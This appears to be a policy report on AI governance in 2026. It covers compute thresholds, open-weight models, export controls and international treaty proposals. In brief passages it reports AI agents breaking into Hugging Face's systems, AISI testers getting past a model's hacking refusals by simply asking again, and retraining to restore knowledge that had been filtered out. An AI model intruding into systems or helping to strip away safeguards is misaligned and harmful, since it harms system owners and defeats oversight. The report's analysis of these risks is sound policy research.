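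Prices, the laboratories' own statements and capacity figures suggest that the controls have made large training runs in China slower and more expensive. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate because the rules changed almost every year, renting chips was allowed until November 2026, and Beijing has created part of the shortage itself. If the new rule survives and Congress passes the three bills, 2027 will be the first year the United States restricts sales, rentals and chipmaking equipment together. China's government has promised countermeasures, and the controls will give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei, even if its chips are worse.

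## How much capable training falls below a compute threshold?

Current law sets compute thresholds at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in three American states. A developer that can train the model it wants with less compute avoids the duties that apply above the threshold, and may need too few chips for export controls to stop it. The value of a threshold therefore depends on what people can train below it, and on how quickly that changes.

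### What small budgets buy

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Anyone can now train a model that does about as well on a standard set of tests, using code that OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy publishes in *nanochat* (2025). By March 2026 training took about two hours on eight rented H100 chips and cost $48, compared with about $43,000 for the original GPT-2. It uses roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a 250,000th of the European threshold. The model can write stories and answer simple questions, though Karpathy says talking to it is a bit like talking to a kindergartener.

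In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 2 billion parameters for about $6,900 at rental prices. They trained it at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 1.4 trillion tokens from public datasets. The run took 17.6 days on RTX 5090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sells to consumers, starting with 24 cards and later using 96. The model's average score on 15 tests of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge came close to that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in September 2024. A shorter run costing $4,400 produced a model that beat Alibaba's previous model of that size.

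Larger open models also fall below the thresholds. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the six-operations rule. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the chip-hours and costs of several others, including DeepSeek V3. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a detailed count for a smaller European model.

| Model | Training FLOP | Cost of chip time | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
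|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-class model | 4 × 10^19 | $48 | 0.0004% |
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10^22 | $6,900 | 0.2% |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | €500,000 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | $2.75 million | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million | 33% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | about $12 million | 67% |

(The six-operations rule gives the FLOP figures for Puro-2B, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek V3. The cost of Apertus assumes $2 per chip-hour.)

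OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, probably belongs near the bottom of this table. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that training it took 2.1 million H100 hours. At the speed the chips achieved in training Apertus, the total would be about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed for standard 16-bit arithmetic, it would be about 7.5 × 10^24. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, estimates 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 1.3 × 10^24 for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses only 13 billion of them at a time.

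Compute and cost don't always rise together. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that took 48 H100s almost 28 days to train, which would cost about $64,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is nine times the price of Puro-2B for less than a quarter of the FLOP. The team designed the run so that outsiders could reproduce any step exactly on different hardware, which made the chips run much more slowly. Two developers with the same budget can therefore end up at very different distances from a compute threshold.

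The prices in the table also leave out salaries and most of the experiments before the final run. For Olmo 3, those experiments took 82 per cent of the chip time spent on training, according to the newsletter item *A Full Accounting of Models GPU Use*. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* puts the final runs for the whole model family at about 1.49 million GPU-hours, so the experiments must have taken nearly 7 million, which would have cost almost $14 million at $2 an hour. A developer who follows the published recipe can skip most of these experiments and train a similar model for far less than the original cost.

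### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Early in 2026 Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a GPT-2-class model had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year (quoted in Willison 2026). Some of that saving comes from better chips, which perform the same operations faster and more cheaply. Better chips don't move a model below a compute threshold, because the law sets the threshold by the number of operations rather than their cost.

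Algorithmic progress does move models below a threshold. It includes any improvement in model design, training procedure or choice of text that achieves the same ability with less compute. Contributors to nanochat cut its training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours in five weeks in early 2026, mostly by switching to a different public dataset. Luo and colleagues saved compute by showing the model the better-rated text later in training and averaging several saved versions of the weights. They estimate that these changes improved the model as much as using 2.4 times more compute with the ordinary method would have.

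AI systems have started to make such improvements themselves. As of April 2026, AI agents had set four recent records in a public contest to train a small model on FineWeb text as fast as possible, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. A technique that works in a run this small may fail in a large one, although *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that most of the gains in a medium-sized version of the contest came from scaling up ideas from the small one.

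Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 results from models developed between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate of about sixfold a year, also with a wide range.

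The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours strict limits on AI development. These estimates describe how fast later developers catch up with an ability another developer already has. Catching up can be easier than the general rate of progress suggests, because a later developer knows that the goal is achievable and can learn from published methods or train on a stronger model's answers. A regulator who wants to know how soon other developers will reach today's best abilities needs a catch-up rate, but this is harder to measure than the general rate because it depends on which pairs of models one compares.

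Puro-2B allows a rough check on these estimates. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 18 trillion tokens, using about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Luo and colleagues nearly matched its performance with Puro-2B 23 months later, using a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This comparison may overstate progress, because Alibaba trained its model far longer than was efficient to get a small model that is cheap to run. The Puro-2B total also leaves out the compute another model used to write the synthetic text in its corpus. One pair of small models can't settle how fast the compute requirement is falling, but this pair doesn't support the highest estimates.

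The previous section's formula for how far a laboratory lags behind a rival, ln(r) / ln(g), also gives the number of years until the compute needed for an ability falls below a threshold. Here *r* is the factor by which the compute needed must fall in total, and *g* is the factor by which it falls each year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
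| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A run of 10^24 FLOP is about the size of Olmo 3's and costs a few million dollars. An ability that now takes a run large enough to trigger the European duties will be within reach of a well-funded university in about two years on the slowest of these estimates, and in about seven months on the fastest.

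### The largest runs grow too

Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold can still cover the most capable models as long as the leading developers keep using more compute. Ansari says in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months.

Suppose one developer stays just below a threshold while a frontier developer increases its compute fourfold each year, and algorithmic progress makes both developers' compute three times as effective each year. After two years, the first developer's effective compute is 9 times what it was and the frontier developer's is 144 times, so the gap between them has grown sixteenfold. Capability doesn't rise in proportion to compute, and the frontier developer's lead on any particular test could even shrink as both approach a perfect score. Still, new abilities should usually appear first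 in models above the threshold.

A compute threshold is useful if the government mainly fears abilities that nobody has seen before. Regulators can test the largest models and strengthen defences before smaller developers catch up, for example by fixing software that the new models can break into. A threshold is much less useful for permanently keeping one particular ability, such as expert help with making a weapon, out of circulation, because developers below the threshold will reach the dangerous level too.

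The AI Act allows the Commission to change its compute threshold but gives no formula, so the Commission must choose between limiting the duties to few developers and holding the permitted level of ability constant. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would limit the duties to fewer developers as training runs grow but would also exempt more models that are already capable. Holding ability constant would require lowering the threshold instead. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, the threshold would have to drop from 10^25 FLOP to about the size of Olmo 3's training run within two years. Universities and small companies would then have to file safety reports designed for companies like OpenAI.

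The American thresholds may not cover every leading model even now. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or two-thirds of the amount that triggers the three state laws. OpenAI has not published the figure, and an outside estimate could easily be wrong by enough that GPT-5 in fact exceeded the threshold. If the estimate is right, a company can build one of the world's best models without training it at the very largest scale.

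### Ability that pretraining compute doesn't measure

Developers can improve a model without a larger pretraining run by doing more reinforcement learning, the practice stage of post-training. Models trained this way learn to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues tested several open models on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, and on the broader MMLU exam.

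| Model | Approximate pretraining FLOP | AIME 2025 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 0.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 × 10^24 | 70.9% | 88.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 78.1% | 86.4% |

Apertus used six times as much pretraining compute as Olmo but solved almost none of the competition problems. The comparison is unfair to Apertus, because its developers focused much more on covering many languages and did not train it to reason at length. But OLMo 2, the previous model of the same size from Olmo's developers, also scored only 0.9 per cent on the same problems. The gap on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, is much smaller. Pretraining compute is therefore a poor guide to how well a model solves problems, though it is a fair guide to how much the model knows.

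Reinforcement learning doesn't have to be expensive. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and got a better model. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.05 million for pretraining, and would cost about $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

The extra FLOP are probably an even smaller share than the extra hours. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six for training. They also tend to run well below their rated speed when generating text, because they wait for data from memory. A reinforcement learning run can therefore keep a cluster busy for weeks without adding much to the total a regulator counts.

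California's threshold includes post-training compute, which closes the most obvious loophole but changes little for mid-sized models. EngGPT2's post-training used 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of its total. Frontier companies use far more compute for reinforcement learning and don't publish how much, so the rule could matter a great deal for them. But it counts every FLOP equally, even though a FLOP of reinforcement learning can add much more problem-solving ability than a FLOP of pretraining.

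Users can also get more ability out of a finished model by using more compute on each question, and this compute isn't counted toward training thresholds. A model with 32 billion parameters takes about 6.4 × 10^10 floating-point operations (FLOP) to generate one token, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A million such attempts at one very hard problem would take 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

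Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognise a correct one. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether a program passes its tests, but it can't determine which of a million proposed drugs would cure a disease, and laboratory work is slow. Repeated attempts are therefore more dangerous in hacking, where a computer can quickly test whether an attack works, than in most of biology.

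Heavy use also needs chips. One person can run a mid-sized model on a few of them, but Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an advanced model at scale takes specialised hardware that usually sits in large data centres and costs more than most people can afford. A government worried about the compute used to generate answers could monitor those data centres. But it would then be supervising what people do with models, which raises harder questions about privacy than limiting who trains them.

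### Training at several sites

Regulators expect to find the largest training runs because such runs need enormous clusters. A run would be harder to find if a developer could spread it over many places. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers in several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many separate contributors lend their computers to a run, and no single organisation is in charge.

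Both use the same basic technique. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the corpus, and the sites regularly combine the results. This used to require extremely fast connections. Newer methods let the copies train for longer between exchanges and send less data each time, often cutting traffic by a factor of about 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

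The largest companies already train across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity to a single site. According to Kryś and colleagues, the biggest runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Spreading a run across sites does little to weaken a threshold, because the law counts the run's total compute wherever the chips are. Governments can also find OpenAI and Google just as easily when they use several data centres.

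Decentralised training could be a bigger problem, but its results are still modest. By mid-2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained a model of about 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents. Prime Intellect trained its model, INTELLECT-1, on about a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold and about 1/1,700 of 10^26 FLOP. Both models did worse in tests than others of similar size, although the developers mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

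Developers have since trained a larger one, Covenant-72B (2026), with 72 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus had, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the European threshold and less than a fifteenth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study from MIRI, concludes that developers could exceed compute thresholds with distributed training at extra cost, and that chip registries and whistleblower programmes would help regulators detect them.

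Nobody knows how much computing power volunteers could contribute. Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers for research on proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. Over a year, that would come to about 3 × 10^25 operations, more than the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against treating this figure as computing power available for training, because simulating proteins is very different from training a language model, and the network would lose much of its speed on the new task.

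Funding also limits decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading start-ups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025. One run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $178 million at the prices used earlier for Apertus-like efficiency. Large companies can also adopt better methods of decentralised training, and they already own far more chips. Spreading a run over many sites doesn't reduce the amount of compute a developer needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay relevant.

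Post-training may be easier to decentralise than pretraining, because it usually requires less communication between computers. A group of volunteers could then improve an existing model's reasoning without pretraining a model themselves. In an early attempt, Prime Intellect trained a reasoning model, INTELLECT-2, this way, but it seemed to do worse in independent tests than the model it started from. It isn't clear whether the decentralised training was the cause.

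A government would find a decentralised run the hardest to stop. If contributors can join without anyone's approval and the network carries on when some of them leave, a court has nobody to order to stop. As of mid-2025 no training system was fully decentralised, according to Kryś and colleagues, although some developers have said they aim to build one. Until they succeed, most decentralised runs will depend on start-ups that have investors and bank accounts, and governments can regulate these start-ups like any other company.

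## Can a government control a model once its weights are published?

Rules on text, chips and compute all restrict the training of models. A person who downloads an open-weight model can skip most of that work because the developer has already collected the corpus, rented the cluster and paid for the failed experiments. A government that limits training therefore also has to decide what to do about models whose weights are already public.

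### What a download replaces

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* At two bytes per parameter, the usual 16-bit format, the weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection could download the compressed version in about three hours, compared with four days for the FineWeb corpus.

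Running a model this large takes more than a home computer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the compressed weights need 18 chips, which would cost $36 an hour at an hourly price of $2 per chip. Training Apertus took far more, with 4,096 chips running at once. Smaller models need much less hardware to run. Olmo 3's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes uncompressed and fit on a single H100.

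Adapting a model can be cheap too. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers used 300 million tokens of extra training to try to restore knowledge they had filtered out. By the six-operations rule, training a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At the chip speed achieved in training Apertus, that is about 110 GPU-hours, or $225. The same job on Kimi K3 would take about 4,500 GPU-hours and cost $9,000, even if every parameter were used for every token.

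These estimates cover only the arithmetic, and the real cost for Kimi K3 would probably be higher because chips work less efficiently on a model spread across many machines. Updating all its weights would also take hundreds of chips just to provide enough memory. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, needs far fewer chips because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

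With more money, a company can turn someone else's weights into a commercial product. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Post-training alone can improve a model considerably. The Chinese developer Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

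A downloader can also remove safeguards. The company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals just by asking again.

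### How far behind are open models?

Most recent measurements put open models well under a year behind closed ones. If they were years behind, publishing them would matter much less to a government worried about new abilities.

| Measured by | Date | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
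| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

(The Epoch AI figures for 2025 and October 2026 come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's testing centre.)

Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests into one score for its May figure. On that index, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

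AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. But these two tests don't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April.

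The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the true gap would be close to CAISI's eight. The post also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse than the original.

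Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as well behind at hacking. CAISI's preliminary estimate of K3's hacking ability is quite uncertain because CAISI based it on a single set of 41 tasks.

The gap may now widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies who expect delays to push Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027 and Moonshot's to about mid-2027. They blame American limits on chips and better defences against distillation. A government can therefore slow the release of new open models by restricting their developers' inputs, but this has no effect on models already published.

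### The letter to Anthropic

A government can control a model most easily before anyone else has the weights. The US government did so in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The law firm Mayer Brown explains the legal basis in an analysis on Mondaq. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence for a particular item.

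The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even one of its own employees in the United States, access to either model. The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

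On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later. Mondaq also carries reports that the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first.

Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but they call the legal approach unprecedented. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that remote access to software is not one. It used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for all foreigners.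 Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

The shutdown worked because Anthropic ran every copy of the models on machines it controlled. It also showed foreign customers that they could lose an American model overnight, which gives them a reason to prefer weights that nobody can take back. Z.ai had already given them an alternative by publishing GLM-5.2 while officials were still debating how to let Anthropic release the two models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.8 for its ability to work as an agent, though CAISI found it less capable than Opus 4.8 at hacking.

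Export law fits the transfer of weights better than the use of a chatbot, because someone who receives the weights gets the technology itself. But American export rules generally exempt published information, so the US government would probably have to act before the developer uploaded the weights if it wanted to use those rules against an open release.

### China's proposed licences

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. Foreigners could still use such a model through an app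 or website, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export.

Published weights can't be recalled, and the draft accordingly exempts technology that is already public. It also suggests "automatic authorization" for open-source releases, which could make the licence a formality. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, but four exceeded 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. A developer could stay under the parameter limit by making its next model slightly smaller, though that model might still rank in the top ten.

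Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register with the government. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open releases and foreign licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. If Beijing applied its licences strictly, it could do more to limit the supply of strong open models than anything Washington has proposed, because the leading open developers are Chinese.

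### Banning models that are already public

The US government has to deal with Chinese models after they are published, and so far it has mainly restricted its own agencies' use of them. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside services developed with its models. The order dates from late July 2026 and became public on 19 October, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The order cites the risk that Chinese authorities could gain access to American data. That concern is strongest when people use DeepSeek's own servers in China. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't need to send DeepSeek any data, although the model could still have hidden flaws.

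A ban on business use would affect many more people. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that in August the White House was still considering one despite an outcry from Nvidia and other technology companies. Officials had also considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says this would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. That seems doubtful for free weights, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a blacklisted company, and someone who downloads a file sends the company nothing of value. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of October the government had not listed any of these laboratories over distillation.

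In November officials were discussing a milder measure, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Straits Times reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The same month, the chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from all federal systems and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that their report did not find that any of the three companies they examined had suffered a cyberattack or data leak because of these models. The chairmen also acknowledge that the use of Chinese models is hard to track, because a company can adapt one and sell it under a new name. They therefore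 want suppliers to list the models in their products. Congress has not enacted any of these recommendations.

A government could also order hosting sites to remove a model. That would stop casual downloaders, but probably not determined ones. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone shared them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove the copies people already had. An order to an American host would have no direct effect on sites in China.

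### Should governments restrict open release?

The main safety argument for restrictions is that attackers can use a public model without supervision. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Some evidence supports this concern. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

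Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more widely, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions. His company's business depends on open models, but it also used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. AISI also lists benefits unrelated to hacking. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work, and rely on it without the provider changing it. Open models are often cheaper too. One long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

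The House chairmen have a different concern, that American companies will come to depend on Beijing. They want the United States to publish more competitive open models of its own, which would reduce that dependence but would not reduce misuse and could increase it.

The case for restricting release seems strongest for a model that can do serious harm no public model can yet do. Delaying such a model by even a few months would let companies repair their software before its release. The case is much weaker for a model that only matches what people can already download. A restriction by one country also achieves little if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model.

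A developer could instead publish a model after removing dangerous knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving hacking material out of training is a good compromise but "not perfect". Hacking is probably harder to leave out than virology, because it draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model built for coding, it described the model's hacking abilities as "emergent".

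### Use and possession

Most of these measures affect what organisations do with a model openly, and few affect who has a copy.

| Measure | Effect on commercial use | Effect on possession |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before publication | Limits use to approved customers | Prevents it, unless the weights leak |
| Order to hosting sites | Makes a model harder to obtain | Slows new downloads but leaves old copies |
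| Ban in government agencies | Ends official use | Little |
| Ban on business use | Ends most open use | Little |
| Duty to disclose use | Discourages it | None |
| Customer checks at data centres | Limits running large models | None |
| Criminal ban on possession | Ends lawful use | Depends on finding copies |

(These are assessments of how each measure would probably work.)

Bans on commercial use can achieve some aims. A bank or an airline has auditors, contracts and a reputation to protect, so it would probably stop using a forbidden model, although a criminal gang would ignore the ban. Compliance by such companies may be enough if the aim is to protect government data or reduce a foreign developer's influence.

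A ban on possessing published weights would apply to criminal gangs too, but the police would have to find the file. Investigators can detect known illegal images by comparing their digital fingerprints, and they could do the same with an unmodified set of weights. A small amount of further training changes the file, so a simple fingerprint no longer matches. In the United States, a ban on publishing or possessing weights would also raise stronger free-speech objections than a limit on training.

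A government keeps some control over the largest models through the data centres that heavy use requires, but this control weakens as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People who use these smaller models don't need to rent computing power, so customer checks at data centres would miss them.

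## Could states restrict training by agreement?

A country that acts alone to limit training mostly restricts its own developers. Companies elsewhere can continue, and a company covered by the limit can move its largest training runs abroad if it can get chips there. Several states could agree to the same limit, but each would want proof that the others were complying.

### What one country gains by stopping

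Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would take a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. These are rough guesses, but the first fits the gaps of three to eight months between open and closed models in the previous section, since the leading open developers are Chinese. The American lead might last a little longer in practice, because a laboratory that has been learning from American models could no longer do so once it caught up.

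Fear of being overtaken also weakens domestic rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes how lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Chinese officials softened their proposals while people there argued that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. If each government cites the other as its reason not to act, a limit that both can check might be easier to accept than one that either adopts alone.

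### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues at the research group MIRI want to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) because they think it could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty is probably the strictest that anyone has worked out in detail.

| Training run | Rule | Models of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | GPT-2-class model |
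| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Puro-2B, EngGPT2, Comma |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Olmo 3 32B, DeepSeek V3, Apertus |

A separate rule bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, mainly to prevent large improvements to existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. Small changes would stay legal, because the cheap retraining described in the previous section falls far below the monitoring threshold.

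Governments would also have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The requirement also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so governments would have to register the 96 gaming cards, with 32 gigabytes each, that finished training Puro-2B.

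The limits on clusters and training runs support each other. At the speed the chips achieved in training Apertus, 16 H100s would need more than six years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would pass 10^22 in a little over three weeks. (The treaty's notes say about a week, which assumes that the chips run at full rated speed.)

The United States and China would manage the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site for any training run above 10^22 FLOP and approve it in writing. This threshold would have covered the Tsinghua team that trained Puro-2B for $6,900, so the team would have needed written approval from an American inspector.

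Countries that stayed out of the agreement would face export controls and sanctions, and then unspecified "other means" if they seemed to be building superintelligence. The agreement would gather chips at declared sites partly so that other states could disable them more easily.

### How the draft treats data and research

Under the treaty, a developer could download public text such as FineWeb as easily as now, but before a monitored run it would have to show inspectors all its training data and code. If it refused, it could be denied permission for the run. Inspectors could not take copies away, and a log would record what they looked at. These precautions are meant to protect personal data and trade secrets, but an American company would still be showing its methods to Chinese officials, who could remember useful ideas.

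Under the draft, monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The draft counts data curation and data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, so a developer could need approval before using a better web-page filter at scale. For a developer with plenty of text, this requirement might matter more than any limit on the text.

The treaty also restricts research into better AI, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include the restriction because the compute needed for a given ability falls, by their estimate, by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same ability out of reach would mean lowering the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

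*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, describes a less intrusive plan that doesn't require anyone to police ideas. The countries that make advanced chips would create an international agency, chips would report their use to it, and the agency could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. But the agency would have the same problem with its limit as the European Commission has with its threshold. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP, after four years the agency would have to lower it to roughly the compute used to train Puro-2B.

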